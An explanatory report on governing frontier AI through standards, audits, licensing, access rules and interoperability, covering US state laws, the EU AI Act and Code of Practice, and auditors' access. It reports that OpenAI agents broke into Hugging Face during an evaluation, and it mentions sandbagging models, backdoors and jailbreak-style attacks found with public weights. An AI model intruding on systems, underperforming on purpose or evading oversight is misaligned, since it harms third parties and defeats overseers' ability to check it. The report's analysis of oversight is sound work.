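# Governing advanced AI models through standards, audits, certification, access rules and interoperability

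## The instruments and the rules that now use them

The governance of frontier AI consists of the laws, voluntary agreements and company policies meant to keep the most capable AI models from causing large-scale harm. Governments and companies mainly use five instruments: safety standards, independent audits, certificates or licences, rules on who may use a model, and requirements that products work with one another. By early December 2026, three US states had passed laws using some of these instruments, and the European Union had begun to enforce its own rules. The US federal government was relying on voluntary arrangements with the leading companies, while a much broader bill was in committee.

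### What a frontier model is

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, code and images, compares its output with the output wanted, and has a computer repeatedly adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer may then train it further on smaller, selected material (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). All this training is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

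Anyone who has a model's weights can copy the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive the model's output. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them or cut the customer off. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and they lose these controls over the downloaded copies.

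The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill now in committee, contains a typical legal definition. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. That much arithmetic would take about 3,200 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, or about four months on 10,000 such chips running at full speed. California, New York and Illinois use the same figure, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

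Few companies can pay for training on this scale, and many others build products on the resulting models. Regulating the developers is therefore convenient, since one correction at the source spares many downstream. But the main reason to regulate them is the harm their models may be able to do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists dangers that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The House bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given help with a weapon that was not publicly available, committed a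 cyberattack or an act such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The danger of cyberattacks prompted Washington to act on AI in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can detect very complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic says the model has found thousands of them, and on 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on such models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says the break-in set off the latest push for safety measures.

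### Five questions

Each instrument answers a different question about a model or its developer.

- What must the developer do? A safety standard is a stated requirement against which someone can check a model or a company. It may come from a statute, from a technical body, or from the developer's own frontier AI framework, a written protocol for finding and reducing catastrophic risks.
- Did the developer do it? In an audit, an outside party compares the facts with stated criteria and gives a reasoned conclusion.
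- Who vouches for the result, and with what effect? A certificate is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or company meets a standard. A licence is a government permission without which the activity is unlawful.
- Who may use the model, and when? Access rules range from a company's decision to admit only vetted customers to a government's ban on exports.
- What must connect to what? An interoperability requirement obliges companies to let their products exchange data or use one another's functions.

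The first three instruments build on one another. An audit needs a standard to measure against, and a licence granted without an audit rests on the developer's word. Much of the current enthusiasm is for audits. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* likens AI auditors to the accounting firms that sign off on corporate accounts. The comparison helps explain the role but makes AI auditing sound more mature than it is, because accountants have long-settled rules for what a correct set of books looks like. By contrast, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes the assessment of AI systems as an open technical and policy problem, in which it is still very hard to build tests that measure what the assessor intends.

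### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company called Northmoor decides to train a model called Heron. The first instrument to apply is a standard, the framework Northmoor has already published. In it, Northmoor promises to add safeguards before going further if any of its models can break into well-defended computer networks without expert help. Some legal duties also begin before Heron exists. Under the House bill, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a large enough model. In the EU, providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

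After training, Northmoor's staff run evaluations, which test what Heron can do, and Heron breaks into the test networks. The framework now applies, and Northmoor must decide whether to release Heron and whether to let its own staff use it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a framework to cover both decisions. Staff use matters too, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a developer's own testing, with no customer involved.

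Under the June order, developers would voluntarily give the government early access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners (A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, 2026). Northmoor takes part, then lets a few security firms use Heron to find and repair flaws in their own software before opening the API to ordinary customers.

If a licence were required, Northmoor would have to obtain it just before that opening. The June order disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). Under European law, the Commission can instead act once a model is on the market, by asking the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

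The audit comes later still. Under the Illinois law, an outside party will check developers' compliance once a year, so Heron may have been on sale for months before anyone independent checks whether Northmoor kept its promise about break-ins. Interoperability also matters after release, when a rival may want its assistant to call on Heron, or a customer may want to move its data and automated workflows to another supplier. An obligation to allow this can conflict with the access rules, because every connected product gives people another way to use Heron's abilities.

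### The rules and their status

Illinois has gone furthest of the three states. Its SB 315 is the first state law to make developers hire an outside auditor every year, though the audit duty starts only in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker almost certainly signed it on Monday 6 July 2026, the date given by Dougherty (2026), who photographed the signing in Chicago for Capitol News Illinois, and by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as 7 July.

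New York amended its RAISE Act to match California's SB 53 more closely. It adopted California's test for a large developer, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Lawmakers told Dougherty's outlet that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, so developers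 have good reason to treat these rules as more than local.

The EU AI Act has separate timetables for general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Amendments have delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and to 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

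No federal rule in the United States yet requires developers to do any of this. Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, and that the accord left open the possibility of later legislation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors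 have no deadline for finishing their work.

The FRONTIER Act would replace voluntary commitments with legal duties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and a referral to two House committees on the day of introduction, with no later action. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

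| Rule | Status, early December 2026 | Coverage | Main instruments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for the most advanced | Standards; regulator's access; power to restrict or withdraw | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million yearly revenue | Standards | Chip Dispatch; Morrison Foerster |
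| New York RAISE Act | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Standards; registration | Davis Polk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | As in California | Standards; yearly audit | Latham & Watkins |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In effect; voluntary for developers | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Early government access | A&O Shearman |
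| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Six signatories | Internal standards; audit | Rugaber and colleagues |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee | Three tiers of developer | Standards; audit; licences for assessors | LegiScan |

No rule in the table uses interoperability as a main instrument. Interoperability requirements usually come from competition law, which has its own history and regulators. The licences in the last row are for organisations that assess developers, not for models.

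### Who falls under the rules, and who escapes

The accord binds only those who signed it. Legislators need a test that also covers companies that would rather not sign, and they have mostly chosen to measure computing power and money. The U.S. House of Representatives bill does this in three tiers.

A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A large frontier developer has also, together with its affiliates, taken in more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. The thresholds for a very large frontier developer are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Large developers would have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether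 they complied with it. Only very large developers would also need an adequacy assessment, in which a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The federal and state tests classify different companies as large. A developer with a model above the computing threshold, $30 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would be large under the House bill but not under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. A firm with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent only $300 million in all to train its model would be large in those three states but remain in the bottom federal tier.

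Both approaches have a gap in how they treat revenue. Under the bill, a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to leave the bottom tier, so a laboratory funded by investors could spend $20 billion and stay there if it had almost no revenue. The drafters presumably wanted to spare young companies, but a model can be dangerous even if it earns nothing.

Computing power is a better proxy for danger, but an imperfect one. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and obtain similar abilities with far less computation. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* notes that the first signed version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, whereas SB 53 does not mention them explicitly. The final New York definition, quoted in *New York Finalizes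 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, depends on the 10^26 figure. Counts of training computation also leave out the computation used when a model is run, which a user can increase by letting the model work longer on a problem or by running many copies at once.

Over time, better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips allow more unremarkable models to exceed it, which is a reason to raise it. The House bill requires the responsible Department of Commerce official to take both kinds of efficiency into account, with a review at least every two years, but allows the official only to raise the thresholds, not lower them. Congress itself would have to act if dangerous abilities began to appear in models below 10^26 operations.

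The June order avoids these problems by testing for the ability itself. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, agencies are to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities and decide at what point a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This could cover a small distilled model and would exclude a huge harmless one. However, nobody can apply such a test until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate a model's operation count before training it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework that companies accepted in August, including its thresholds and the models it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given model should have gone through government testing, and a small developer may struggle to find out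 whether its next model should.

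## Safety standards: what a developer is measured against

Laws and company policies use four kinds of safety standard. They differ mainly in how dangerous a model can be while its developer still meets them.

A disclosure standard requires a developer to publish something. California's SB 53, for example, requires a frontier AI framework, and Northmoor can satisfy that part of the law by putting one online. A process standard, such as the EU's Code of Practice, requires a developer to follow set steps for managing risk, though a company can follow every step carefully and still reach the wrong answer. A capability threshold ties a safeguard to a test result. Under Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, if a model could do X, the company had to have safeguard Y in place or pause. An outcome standard, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, requires that the risk remaining after all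 safeguards be acceptable.

Outcome standards are closest to what the public wants but the hardest to check. Anyone can see whether Northmoor has published a framework, but whether Heron's remaining risk is acceptable depends on events that have not happened. Most rules therefore combine different kinds of standards.

### SB 53: write a framework, publish it, follow it

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These include its thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, its mitigations, its use of third parties to assess the risks and mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

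SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds. Northmoor promised extra safeguards for models capable of unaided break-ins, but it could have chosen a much higher threshold. It may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But breaking the framework in force is itself a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million that only the attorney general can seek.

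A large developer releasing a new model must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an event like July's break-in at Hugging Face would probably go unreported unless the agents had also deceived their own developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition.

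The reasoning behind this light approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify". Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report written with Scott Singer and eleven others, Ziosi (2026) calls this an evidence dilemma. On this account, SB 53 is partly a way to collect evidence. The state trusts companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies check the claims, and later laws can draw on what they learn.

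SB 53 is weaker on checking compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this its main complaint soon after the law passed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California had considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it included yearly third-party audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely. Ziosi and her co-authors accept that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, SB 53 is mostly a disclosure standard backed by a penalty.

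### The EU Code, step by step

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further into how a company should reach its decisions. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. Signing is optional, and as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. Nor does following the Code conclusively prove compliance. A signatory takes these steps:

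1. **Write a framework.** It must set out how the company will decide whether risks are acceptable, what safeguards each level of risk calls for, and when the company expects its models to reach the next level. The EU's AI Office receives an unredacted copy.
2. **Identify the risks.** The company must always consider the four dangers on the Commission's list, such as cyber offence and loss of control. It must also look for others and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.
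3. **Analyse them.** The company tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate may be a number or a word such as "moderate".
4. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** For each of the four listed risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
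5. **Proceed, or fix and repeat.** If the risks are unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess them again before going on. If necessary, it must hold the model back, restrict it or recall it.
6. **Report.** By the time of release, the company gives the AI Office a report justifying its decision, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, it may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

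After release, the company keeps monitoring the model. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure in which the model was involved, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It must reassess its framework at least once a year.

The Code combines a process with capability thresholds and an outcome test, but the company chooses the thresholds and defines what is acceptable. The main difference from SB 53 is that the company must justify those choices to a regulator that sees the full documents.

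At the third step, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release, in addition to running its own tests. There are two exceptions. The first applies when the company cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it means that a shortage of them does not by itself stop a release.

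The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has normally been through the full process already. The new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios, must score at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and must have no known features likely to increase the risk materially. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company training three sizes of model at once, as Anthropic does with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, it need not repeat all the work.

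A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the Code. The benchmark condition limits this potential loophole, because a new model cannot rely on an older one that it outscores.

### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

The U.S. House bill tries to define how much risk is acceptable. Mitigation is adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. Licensed outside assessors (IVOs) would apply this test to very large developers.

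The bill gives no formula. The natural reading is that the benefit, B, must exceed the probability of a catastrophe, p, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Suppose that Heron's benefits over its commercial life come to $5 billion, and that the only catastrophe worth counting is a cyberattack on power grids that would cost $1 trillion. Heron passes if

$5 billion > p × $1 trillion,

which means that p must be below 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

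An assessor might estimate p by multiplying three guesses: the chance that a capable group tries to use Heron for such an attack, the chance that it gets past the safeguards, and the chance that the attack then succeeds on this scale. If each is 10%, p is 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion and Heron passes comfortably. If a second assessor puts each at 20%, p is 0.8%, the expected loss is $8 billion and Heron fails. Nobody has data good enough to choose between 10% and 20% for any of these. Experience would not settle it soon either. About 600 comparable models would have to complete their commercial lives without a catastrophe before that record alone gave 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 200.

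The benefits are also uncertain, and the definition does not specify a baseline for measuring them. If rival products already provide 90% of what Heron offers, an assessor could count the whole $5 billion or only the $500 million that Heron adds. If only the $500 million counts, Heron fails even by the optimistic estimate. The test also allows more danger from a more useful model, since multiplying the benefits by ten would raise the permitted p to 5%. It counts every anticipated benefit but leaves out smaller disasters. For example, an incident that killed 40 people and caused $900 million in damage would fall below the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

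The test still has some use. In the Heron example, an estimate of 0.01% or of 10% would lead to the same verdict even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, so an assessor could still approve clearly safe models and reject clearly dangerous ones. Requiring assessors to write down their guesses also lets others dispute them. But many frontier models are likely to fall in between, where the verdict would depend heavily on who made the estimate. The EU Code sensibly addresses this problem with an explicit safety margin, which the House bill's definition lacks.

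### Who writes the standards, and how long it takes

Assessors need agreed ways of measuring, and these usually come from technical bodies. The main one in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Congress ordered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework at the start of 2021, and NIST published it two years later as voluntary guidance. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which develops tests for advanced models. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that CAISI has no regulatory authority and that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the center.

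The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so one proposed when Newsom signed SB 53 would appear around autumn 2028.

Europe has already had to change its AI Act because the standards supporting it were late. Under the Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to prepare standards for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The duties for these systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, and Cuatrecasas'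 *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* describes businesses' concern that the date was approaching without enough standards or guidance.

The first proposal for a delay would have linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, with a final date of 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Lawmakers instead settled on fixed dates, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Late standards were the stated reason for the new dates, though the amendments had other reasons too. If the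 standards are late again, the duties will apply without them unless the EU changes the law again.

These delays did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, for which the EU had chosen a faster method. Independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Code of Practice in under a year. They managed this partly by requiring companies to keep up with the best methods, or the "state of the art", without specifying many of the details.

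For some risks, developers may have no adequate method to follow. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, raises this objection to a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June. The blueprint calls for severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits, which Khan argues all depend on methods that do not yet exist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), and she says the same of cyber and weapons capabilities. She considers disclosure the part Congress could start quickly, since companies' published frameworks and SB 53 already offer templates.

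Much of her objection to OpenAI's plan also applies to the FRONTIER Act. An applicant for an IVO licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and Commerce would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The duty to undergo assessment would begin no earlier than a year after Commerce first licensed an IVO with capacity to do the work. This delay avoids requiring assessments before there are assessors, but the assessors might still not know how to measure loss of control. If Commerce applied the licensing test strictly, it might have to refuse every applicant.

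### Should developers write their own standards?

The case for letting developers write the details is strong if official standards are slow and the science is unsettled, because developers know their models best and can revise a framework in weeks. King praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping technical standards out of the statute, arguing that criteria that suit today's models will soon be misguided or irrelevant. He thinks the model itself may eventually be the wrong thing to regulate, because customers change how models behave after release. The policy analyst Dean Ball has used similar arguments to defend SB 53 for not being prescriptive.

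The charge on the other side is that developers both set the homework and mark it. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks these policies, and her examples are specific:

- xAI's framework of August 2025 barred deployment of a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.
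- In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as having high cyber capability. Critics said its framework then required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.
- Google released an updated Deep Think mode that more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning benchmark, and at first pointed to safety evaluations of the earlier model. It later said that it had carried out more.

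OpenAI and Google deny breaking their rules, and a watchdog looks for failures, but no independent party had the authority to settle either dispute before release. The cases offer some support for California's approach, because critics found the discrepancies by comparing the companies' published commitments with what they did. However, publication did not give anyone the power to correct those discrepancies.

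Anthropic's case is more troubling for SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise little, because it penalises them for breaking their frameworks but not for writing weak ones.

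The two camps agree more than their argument suggests. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the standards but wants the government to have final authority over them. Khan would allow companies to contribute to test methods if the methods are published, others validate them and a public body controls the final text. Otherwise, she warns, "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". Gallagher points to accounting, where an expert non-profit board writes the rules for company accounts under a federal regulator's oversight.

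ARI goes too far in asserting that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, because the U.S. House of Representatives bill includes an outcome test. But that test covers only very large developers. For developers in the tier below, the bill relies instead on the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for every framework, which could stop a company from complying with an almost empty document. The department would have 180 days to write the requirements.

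## What auditors are allowed to see and test

Minimum requirements for frameworks will achieve little unless someone can check whether developers meet them. An auditor with only a customer's access to Heron would learn almost nothing about whether Northmoor had kept its promise about break-ins, because Northmoor's filters would block most of the relevant requests. The auditor could find out whether Heron passed the threshold and what Northmoor did next if also allowed to run Heron without the filters, read the test records and question the staff.

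### From the public product to the company's files

Auditors borrow their terms for levels of access from software testing. With black-box access, they can send a model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access also gives them some information about what happens inside the model, and white-box access gives them the weights and all the internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, data and internal test results.

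| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | Use Heron as a customer does | That a safeguard now in use fails | What Heron could do without its safeguards; anything before release |
| Unfiltered API (black-box) | Query Heron with filters off and read its reasoning | That Heron has a dangerous ability | That Heron lacks one |
| Fine-tuning and word probabilities (grey-box) | Train Heron further; see how likely each possible next word was | Abilities that safety training has hidden; more precise estimates from fewer tests | Which internal processes produce the behaviour |
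| Weights and internals (white-box) | Inspect and alter Heron's internal signals | Failures that outputs alone would miss; some evidence that a failure is absent | Proof of safety; how Northmoor uses Heron |
| Records, staff and internal deployments | Read test reports and logs; interview employees | Whether Northmoor followed its framework | What Heron can do, beyond what Northmoor's own tests found |

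The unfiltered version matters because a refusal can have several causes. Heron may be unable to break into a network, it may have been trained to decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Developers can remove the last two causes by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Reading the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working on a problem, also helps auditors tell whether it is unable or unwilling to do a task.

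Auditors who can fine-tune a model can test for harmful abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Such abilities often remain after safety training, and a small number of new examples can bring them back. Customers could do the same if Northmoor lets them fine-tune Heron, and so could anyone who steals the weights.

Auditors cannot make up for lacking one kind of access by getting more of another. Even with complete access to Heron's weights, they could not tell whether Northmoor's managers had read the test results before approving the release. They also could not find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour) from internal memos alone, however many they read.

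### The case against testing outputs alone

When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, the publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had mostly been black-box. Their main objection to black-box audits is that a model accepts too many possible inputs for auditors to try more than a tiny fraction, so auditors have to guess which ones matter.

A clean test result may prove little. Suppose an auditor sends Heron 3,000 randomly chosen requests of the kind customers send, and none produces a dangerous answer. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such requests would produce one. If Heron handles 10 million requests a day, it could still give almost 10,000 dangerous answers daily. This estimate also doesn't cover attackers, who do not choose their requests at random.

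White-box access lets an auditor search more efficiently for inputs that make a model fail. A computer can calculate how a small change to the input would move the model towards a forbidden answer, make the change and repeat. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using models with public weights, and then found that the attacks also worked on the closed models. An auditor can also alter a model's internal signals directly, which sometimes exposes failures that are hard to trigger with any input.

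Internal access may even provide evidence that a fault is absent. The paper's example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. To test whether a model panders to users' politics, a black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of it. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal signals distinguish conservative from liberal users. If they do not, the model has little basis for treating the two groups differently.

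*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box testing, calling it the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box testing works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access and observes what the system does. These points are sound, but they support black-box testing only as a starting point, and Casper and colleagues do not propose abandoning it.

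A better reason for caution is that white-box methods have a short record on the models that matter most. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise in detecting models that deliberately underperform, several white-box methods looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

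### How much difference access and time make

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, partly to clarify the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They based the levels on published evaluation reports, existing standards and discussions with experts.

- **Level 1** gives evaluators a black-box API, unfiltered versions, visible reasoning and basic information about training and safeguards. It might suit a minor update.
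- **Level 2** adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the filters' responses and detailed descriptions of the company's own tests. It might suit a model with significantly greater abilities than the last.
- **Level 3** adds the model's internals, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data. It might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

They consider the second level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today, because they think that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain.

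Evaluators are also limited by time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses, but seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access is also less useful on a short deadline, because evaluators have less time to read the material it provides.

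Their paper classifies access but does not measure its effect. The non-profit evaluator METR has since had unusually generous access, and its reports give some idea of how much that helped. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, with the raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could therefore study the risks from models that no customer had seen. But any company could quietly withdraw before approving the release of its information, and METR says that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested.

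The Hugging Face break-in provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

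The investigators also obtained the messages that the agents had left for one another on a shared board, which let them test whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random and found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected only because the agent in each had used the board. Allowing for some overlap, this brought the total to about 1,300, and METR estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

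After the first visit, METR had told OpenAI that it could not draw confident conclusions. On the later visits, it reconstructed files and approximate times, and corrected mistakes. For example, it learned on the third visit that a recurring label it had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name. METR gained time and data together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The case still shows the danger of relying on a developer's selection of the evidence, even when the developer is cooperative, because METR could not have measured how much was missing without the second set of records.

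METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need after such an incident, including the ability to run every model involved and searches of the training data.

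### When a model can tell that it is being tested

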